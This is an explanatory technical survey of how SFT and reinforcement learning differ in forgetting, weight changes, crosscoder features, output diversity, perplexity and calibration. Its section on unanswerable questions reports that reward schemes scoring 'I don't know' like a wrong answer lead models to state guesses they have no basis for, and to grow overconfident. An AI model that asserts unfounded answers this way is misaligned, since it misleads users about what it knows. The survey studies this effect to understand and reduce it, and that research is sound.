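Here y is a response, π is the model in training and A is the advantage. Training averages each loss over many prompts. SFT takes its responses from an outside source ρ, such as a person or a stronger model, while reinforcement learning samples them from π itself and treats them as fixed when calculating the update. The advantage can also be negative, in which case the update makes the response less likely.

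Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model more likely to write text that it would almost never have written before, whereas a reinforcement learning update can use only responses that the model itself produces.

### The nearest way to be right

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly in a short form 40% of the time, correctly with a long derivation 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, the new distribution is 80% short answers and 20% derivations. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering always gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those that are always correct:

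$$q^* = \arg\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] = 1$$

In the example, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If a teacher always writes the long derivation, a model that copied the teacher perfectly would also always be correct, but its divergence from the original model would be log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

A policy-gradient update moves the model towards its own output distribution filtered for correct answers, and the next update starts from the result. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting one, even without a penalty on KL divergence. The reward must be 0 or 1, the possible policies must form a mathematically convenient family, and each update must fit the filtered distribution almost exactly. They acknowledge that neural networks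 do not generally belong to such a family.

Small gradient steps can also lead to a different result. If the model in the example stored one adjustable score for each kind of response, a small step would raise the score of the short answer four times as fast as that of the derivation, because the model writes the short answer four times as often. Over many steps the derivation could nearly disappear, leaving the model with essentially one way of answering instead of two. The model would then be about 1.3 bits from its starting point, still much closer than the copy of the teacher is.

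### Distance and forgetting

To see how much models forget, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct responses from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

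They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Since poor settings could make either method look bad, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the model improved at the new one. With SFT, improvement on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

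The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. They needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a small network and trained it to answer a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 3, it could answer 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost.

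The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)]$$

where τ is the new task and π₀ is the original network. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), whichever method had produced the network. In the language models the R² was 0.71. The divergence in the theorem runs in the opposite direction, from π to π₀, and it predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small network, with an R² of 0.93.

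If distance from the original network determines how much is forgotten, SFT on examples close to that network should cause little forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model's responses, so this evidence comes only from the small network.

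Another experiment, on the chemistry task, tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old skills because the model trains on its own responses or because it is penalized for wrong ones. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which trained the model on fixed examples of good and bad responses written by other models, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore appears to come from sampling from the model's own distribution.

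### Two peaks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data but explained it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). After training each model on one task, they tested it on the others, on harder mathematics and on safety. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated the SFT examples. In the table, the gain is the improvement on the trained task and the drop is the average decline on the rest, both in percentage points.

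| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

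Chen and colleagues were surprised that reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Let π* be the ideal policy for the task and π the model's policy. SFT minimises D_KL(π* ‖ π), which becomes large if the model gives little probability to something that π* does often, so the model learns to cover everything in π*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises D_KL(π ‖ π*), which becomes large if the model often does something that π* rarely does. The model can keep this divergence small by settling on a single peak of π*, so one might expect reinforcement learning to abandon old skills for a new one.

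A simulation with bell curves shows when this expectation fails. The target had two peaks, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. By the time the model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.64 under SFT.

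The result reversed when the model started with two bell curves, one already near the old peak. Reinforcement learning moved the other curve to the new peak and barely changed the first, while SFT took probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like this second case because they can already do many different things. When the researchers placed the new peak further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

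Old knowledge is easy to preserve in the simulation because each curve has its own position and width. But a language model uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so an update for one can disturb the other. Chen and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of intuition and leave a full theory to later work.

Their experiments on real models do rule out some other explanations. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison between responses, learned less but also forgot little.

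### When the model's own answers are not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT, in which the original model generates five responses to each prompt and is then trained with SFT on the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one produced by this filtering is nearest to the original model's. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B's scores on other tasks fell by an average of 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 points they fell after SFT on another model's responses.

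The model moved far from its starting point, with an estimated KL divergence from the original of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Repeated training on a fixed set of examples probably pushed it well past the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left the model less accurate on the trained task. When the researchers had the model write fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data, it learned the task with little or no forgetting. A nearby target therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and the data also has to be updated as the model changes.

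These experiments also weaken the case for KL divergence as a general measure of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across all their models, methods and tasks. Training Llama 3.2 1B with GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 without lowering its performance on other tasks, while SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 48.4 and lowered that performance by 28.9 points. KL divergence separates GRPO from SFT well within each task, but the same value can correspond to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

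### How many weights change

Old knowledge might survive reinforcement learning because the training changes only a small part of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, yet 86% of its weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models they examined.

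The changed weights were spread through nearly every layer. When the researchers froze all the other weights and retrained the model from the same starting point, they got almost the same result. With one algorithm, 94% of the final weights matched those from full training.

Much of the apparent inactivity comes from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value unchanged. Near 0.01, the gaps between numbers are only about 0.00006, so the format can record much smaller changes.

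*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allowed for these uneven gaps when counting unchanged weights. In its sample, between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. But when the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights changed too. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, and the models performed identically even though almost all of their weights changed.

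### Where the changes go

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why reinforcement learning makes larger changes in some places than in others. Zhu and colleagues examined five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected if the changes were random.

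To describe where the changes fell, they used *singular value decomposition*, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and produces output in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest patterns define the matrix's *principal directions*. SFT rotated these directions and changed their strengths considerably, while reinforcement learning left both nearly unchanged and rarely changed the individual weights that contributed most to them.

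According to Zhu and colleagues, this happens because each on-policy update can change the model's outputs only slightly, and the structure that pretraining created steers these small updates away from the principal directions. To test the role of that structure, they rearranged the weights of two layers in a way that left the network's outputs unchanged. In those layers, the overlap between the resulting weight changes and those from an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. Training only the principal weights also worked worse than training the others.

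However, which weights are trained sometimes makes little difference. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and applied RLVR. They tried 20 random choices on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all of them matched or beat training all the weights on mathematics and a sorting task. Any two choices had only about 0.5% of their weights in common. The method needed a much higher learning rate, and it failed when only around 0.01% of the weights were trained. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the useful changes lie in very few independent directions (about 44 for one model and task), and that almost any large enough set of weights can produce them.

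So whether a weight changed doesn't tell us whether the model kept or lost the knowledge connected with it. In the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how they measured size. Sparsity didn't predict forgetting, because it disappeared in float32.

SimPO gives another reason not to infer forgetting from weight changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SimPO training left 86.5% of a model's weights unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that a SimPO-trained model avoided the principal directions. In the chemistry experiment, however, the model trained with SimPO forgot old skills much as the one trained with SFT did. These runs used different models and data, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method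 can change few weights and avoid the principal directions without being guaranteed to preserve old skills.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

Weights are hard to interpret because a network spreads each piece of information across many of them. A *crosscoder* instead compares what two networks compute when they read the same text. It is a separate, smaller network that takes the activations of both and describes them with a common list of *features*, of which only a few are active at once. For a token x, it computes

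$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the activation of model i, f is the list of features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second formula reconstructs each model's activation from the shared features. Training minimises the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features.

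Each feature has one set of reconstruction weights for the original model O and another for the trained model T. Their relative size shows which model makes more use of feature k:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert_1}{\lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(O)} \rVert_1 + \lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model, and a score near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to the original.

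*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT models learned from full solutions written by a larger Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning models received a reward only for the final answer.

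Most features scored near 0.5 under both methods. After SFT, many features also scored above 0.8, and a noticeable number scored near 0, meaning the trained model had largely stopped using them. Few features scored in either range after reinforcement learning. The features most specific to the SFT models appeared early and mostly stayed in place, while those specific to the reinforcement learning models kept changing until late in training. The pattern was the same in a Llama model.

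The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the learning rate for SFT was 50 times higher than for reinforcement learning, and the SFT models had to imitate long solutions in another model's style. The higher learning rate could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried similar ranges of learning rates for both methods and still found that SFT caused more forgetting. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer of each network, and the comparison would miss any feature they didn't learn.

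### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format

Shi and colleagues also tested the models on questions outside mathematics. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Model | MATH500 (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) | HeadQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 36.1 |
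| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 32.7 |

The fall from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA may reflect a failure to give answers in the form the test required, rather than a severe loss of everyday knowledge. The smaller base model scored only 20.1%, about what guessing would give on five-option questions, and rose to 50.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The mathematics problems can hardly have taught it that much common sense, so it must have known many of the answers already and failed to give them in that form.

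SFT could have caused the same kind of failure in the larger model. That model's score fell by only 2.5 points on medical questions and 7.5 on science questions, which would be odd if training had erased a large part of its general knowledge. The scores alone can't show how much it lost. Shenfeld and colleagues raise the same concern about their own benchmarks, so they also compared how models represented random paragraphs from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means that each paragraph keeps the same close neighbours, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had changed more than the form of the answers, although a rearranged representation may still contain the same facts.

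Shi and colleagues tried to show directly that the base models had the knowledge. They took questions that a base model got wrong and its reinforcement learning version got right, and looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement learning version. They found 50 such features shared across all five general tests for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Strengthening these features in the base models, with no further training, corrected some of the answers, including about 56% of the selected SciQ questions for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching the features off in the reinforcement learning versions made them get some of the questions wrong.

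Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. The base model had answered all the selected questions wrong, so any disturbance that made it choose again at random would correct about a quarter of its answers on a four-option test. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 12.5% on OpenBookQA, a four-option elementary science test. The SciQ result is much harder to explain by chance. It supports the view that reinforcement learning partly helps a model use what it already encodes, as the random rewards seemed to do in the household experiments.

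### Mathematics training on Qwen3-14B

A larger study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the contrast between the methods is common. Across more than 20 published reasoning models, whether gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks depended more on the training method than on the model's size or type. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

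They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on step-by-step solutions from a larger model. The base model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with SFT. Both methods also improved other kinds of reasoning, such as science and planning, but SFT lowered the score on a programming test from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%.

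The methods differed most on tasks that needed little reasoning:

| Test | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Answer format also affects these scores. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so a model could get about half of them right by guessing. The SFT model's score of 2.3% must mean that it usually failed to give a usable answer. Even the base model scored below chance, so part of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from clearer answers.

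Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations by reducing them to their two main directions of variation and measuring how far the average moved. On mathematics, the average moved 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with SFT. On the tasks in the table, it moved almost equally far, 36.9 and 38.2, although the SFT model did far worse. This crude measure therefore can't explain why one model kept its abilities and the other did not. The two methods differed more clearly in their effect on output probabilities. Reinforcement learning changed these less, and in mathematics it mostly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while SFT also changed many words with no clear connection to the task.

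### A representation that contracts

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, present evidence that seems to point the other way. They measured how many directions a model's activations make substantial use of. For a large sample of text, let pᵢ be the share of the variation that lies along direction i. The *effective rank* is

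$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If the activations vary equally in two directions, the effective rank is 2. If 90% of the variation lies in one direction and 10% in the other, it is about 1.4.

They followed Tülu 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, through its post-training. The effective rank rose during SFT and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, then fell steadily during RLVR. The fall means that the model was using fewer directions, or using them less evenly.

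Its responses also became less varied. The model was tested on a set of competition mathematics problems before and after 2,400 steps of RLVR. It did better after the training when it had 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when it had 256. RLVR had made some successful methods more reliable, but the model had nearly stopped producing others that occasionally worked.

A lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge. Li and colleagues found a long phase of pretraining in which the effective rank fell while models became much better at answering factual questions. But directions with little variation can still matter. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in one small model reduced its accuracy on SciQ from 83.8% to 22.5%, while removing the strongest directions had little effect. A contraction could therefore either organise knowledge better or remove something useful.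 The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the contraction may not have caused the loss of variety.

The result is compatible with the high similarity that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Their score depends on which paragraphs have similar representations, while effective rank depends on how widely the representations spread. Most paragraphs can keep the same neighbours even if some directions shrink moderately. The studies also started from different points, since Tülu had already been through SFT and DPO before RLVR.

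### Reshaping and pruning

Reinforcement learning might keep a model's knowledge but change how the model uses it (*reshaping*), or it might remove knowledge that doesn't help earn reward (*pruning*). The meaning of both terms depends on what researchers measure.

| Measurement | Reshaping would mean | Pruning would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Response probabilities | The model still gives the same responses, in different proportions | Some responses become too rare to find by sampling |
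| Weights | Many small changes leave the main patterns intact | Some of the main patterns weaken or disappear |
| Crosscoder features | Shared features become more or less active | The trained model no longer uses some of the original features |
| Effective rank | Activations vary in new directions, but just as widely | Activations hardly vary in some directions that the model used before |
| Benchmark scores | Scores recover when the question or answer format changes | Scores stay low however someone asks the question |

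Evidence from weights and features suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reshapes the pretrained model. The fall in performance with 256 attempts is the best evidence here for pruning, but it shows pruning of responses, which may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Suppose a model solves a problem by an unusual method in 1% of its attempts. It has a 92% chance of using the method at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 2.5%. The model now almost never uses the method, but the network may still encode every fact and step the method requires.

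Experiments on narrow tasks may also understate how strongly reinforcement learning pushes a model to discard knowledge. Most of these experiments trained models of 14 billion parameters or fewer on a single kind of problem, in runs much shorter than those at leading laboratories. A reward for mathematics does nothing to preserve a model's knowledge of medicine, but a short run that keeps the model near its starting distribution also puts little pressure on that knowledge to change.

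## What post-trained models stop doing and what they forget

Knowledge is *suppressed* if the network still encodes it but the model's behaviour no longer shows it, and *erased* if the network no longer encodes it. A little further training might make suppressed knowledge available for a new goal, but a model would have to learn erased knowledge again. Some of the strongest evidence of lost knowledge comes from testing how well post-trained models predict ordinary text.

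### Perplexity after RLHF

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens, it is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

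*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, and versions of them adapted by RLHF, predicted nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC news, scientific papers and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions were consistently worse than their base models. This was true even for the chat conversations, and not only for text such as web pages, which a chat assistant rarely has to write.

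Higher perplexity doesn't by itself mean that a model has less knowledge. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the likelier one comes next 65% of the time. A model that gives the likelier token a probability of 0.65 has a perplexity of about 1.91. A model that gives it 0.9 has a perplexity of about 2.40, even though both models rank the same token as likelier. Rescaling the second model's probabilities could remove the difference.

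To check for this, Li and colleagues used the Shannon game, which counts the wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one, regardless of their probabilities. They tested Llama 2 on passages whose last word is missing. After RLHF, the average number of wrong guesses rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. RLHF had therefore changed the order of the predictions as well as their confidence. The larger chat model still produced the exact word almost as often as its base model (66.5% of passages versus 67.6%), so the extra wrong guesses probably came mostly from passages where its first choice was wrong.

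Li and colleagues then trained the base and RLHF models further on text from each collection. This might have quickly restored the ability to predict if RLHF had only hidden it, but the RLHF models remained worse at prediction than the base models. The researchers conclude only that the ability is not trivial to recover, and say a full answer is beyond the scope of their work. They compared base models with chat models that had usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well, so the results can't show how much of the damage came from reinforcement learning.

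### Why an agent might predict less well

The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own writing. When they continued their own text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 responses from the RLHF models to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the responses to a prompt. These repeated passages, which they call *anchor spans*, tended to appear in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

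Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that an agent needs a predictable future. A base model samples from all plausible continuations, and one bad token can send the rest of a document off course. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being incoherent, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one incoherent token. Planning also helps little if the agent can't control what it will do later. An agent can reduce both problems by keeping to responses it can reliably continue, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty of human writing. They conclude that a model of fixed size must therefore trade off predicting well against acting well.

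This explains the repetition better than it explains the higher perplexity on human text. A model could be confident when predicting its own text and appropriately uncertain when predicting human text, because the preceding text usually shows which kind it is. The RLHF models partly behaved this way. On human text, they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, and they became extremely confident only on their own text. Explaining the trade-off also requires assuming that the model lacks the capacity for both abilities, which the experiments didn't test by varying capacity alone. Li and colleagues suggest that a system could use a separate base model for prediction, which would avoid the problem.

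No one appears to have published a repeat of these perplexity tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models have instead measured related properties, such as how varied their answers are and whether their confidence is justified.

### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. The developers had taken the same base model along three routes:

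- *Think* learned from 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- *Instruct* started from the Think model after its supervised stage, learned from responses by a wider range of models, then went through the same two later stages.
- *RL-Zero* went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect on this diversity as a share of the base model's diversity.

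| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of diversity on average, but it could cause more on particular tasks. On school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct model. The RL-Zero variants kept more of the base model's diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of those problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so they kept more partly because they had changed less.

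*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also suggests that SFT affects what reinforcement learning does afterwards. Applied directly to a base model that was still partway through pretraining, reinforcement learning helped the model solve more mathematics problems, whether it had one attempt at each or 32. After SFT, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

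Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained for following instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for one programming test. Each model solved 94% to 97% of the school mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model could evidently solve nearly all of them, though it succeeded on only 56% of single attempts.

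The loss of diversity matters more when a question has no single correct answer. On a set of conversations about contested values, the Think model's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories also converge on the same emotional arcs and kinds of opening, even when developers use training methods meant to preserve diversity.

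### Narrow output and the knowledge behind it

Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover the lost diversity by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the harder tasks, while diversity hardly changed. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights, not in the format of the answer. This doesn't show that post-training erased the diversity, because suppressing it would also change the weights.

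The Instruct route gives some evidence of suppression. Its supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already lost most of its variety, and restored a median of 40% of what was lost. The model must either have still been able to produce more varied answers or have learned to do so easily. But it was trained on new responses written by several other models, so the experiment can't show whether the knowledge was recovered or new.

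Other parts of the format may matter more than the reasoning. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat systems use to separate the user's words from the assistant's make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even when the system samples more randomly. If removing the markers restores some variety, the model can still produce it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT reduces variety more in larger models.

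### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A well-calibrated model gets 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence right. Calibration matters for goal-general knowledge because an agent needs to know how far to trust its beliefs, whatever its goal.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. Across more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

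Next-token prediction can produce calibration without anyone explicitly training for it. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its average loss by at least 0.033 bits per question. If the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer, this correction is easy to learn, and training should find it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss, but they partly assume that training finds the easy ones.

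A reward for correct answers or preferred responses provides no such correction. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Among three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which would explain why it harmed calibration less. But SFT greatly reduced diversity in Olmo, so diversity and calibration can suffer at different stages.

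*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the effect during reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. One measure of calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of that error existed before this training, as one might expect of a model that had already been post-trained.

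A model does not have every form of good calibration before reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many reasoned answers from its starting models and found that they nearly always gave their final decision a high probability, so there were no well-calibrated answers for reinforcement learning to make more likely. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, though those models were underconfident.

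Extra supervised training can repair some of the damage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Training them on examples of calibrated confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 34 points to 14 on familiar kinds of problem, and from 47 to 25 on unfamiliar ones. But on the unfamiliar problems, the models became slightly worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The training had partly just lowered their confidence in general, which they could do without recovering knowledge of when they are likely to be wrong.

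### Questions that have no answer

Reinforcement learning can also make a model state things it has no basis for. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to most benchmarks giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a training reward does the same, a guess with even a small chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

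Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of reinforcement learning on four small models. They made mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by removing a number needed to solve them, and told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, the models wrote this much less often. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded the models for declining to answer those.

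| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable mathematics | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on a solvable mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for mixed training. The three larger models learned to recognise most of the unsolvable problems while still solving most of the easier solvable ones. Their accuracy on school mathematics fell by only two to five points. They could therefore tell many solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but ordinary training had not rewarded them for acting on the difference.

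The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. None of the training problems were about facts, so the behaviour had spread to a new subject. But every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that answered "I don't know" to most factual questions would also have scored well. The smallest model hardly improved on mathematics, so it may never have had the ability to recover.

### A grammar with deleted rules

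None of these tests reveals everything a model knew before post-training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* by inventing a language. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into a pair. Each symbol in the pair expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, producing 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols, and each could expand in six ways at each level. The six expansions work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two symbols, so every valid sequence has exactly one interpretation.

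The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token in these sequences until it had learned the grammar. They then deleted half the grammar's rules, leaving three expansions for each symbol, and continued next-token training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Nothing in the new data contradicted the deleted rules or explicitly penalised them.

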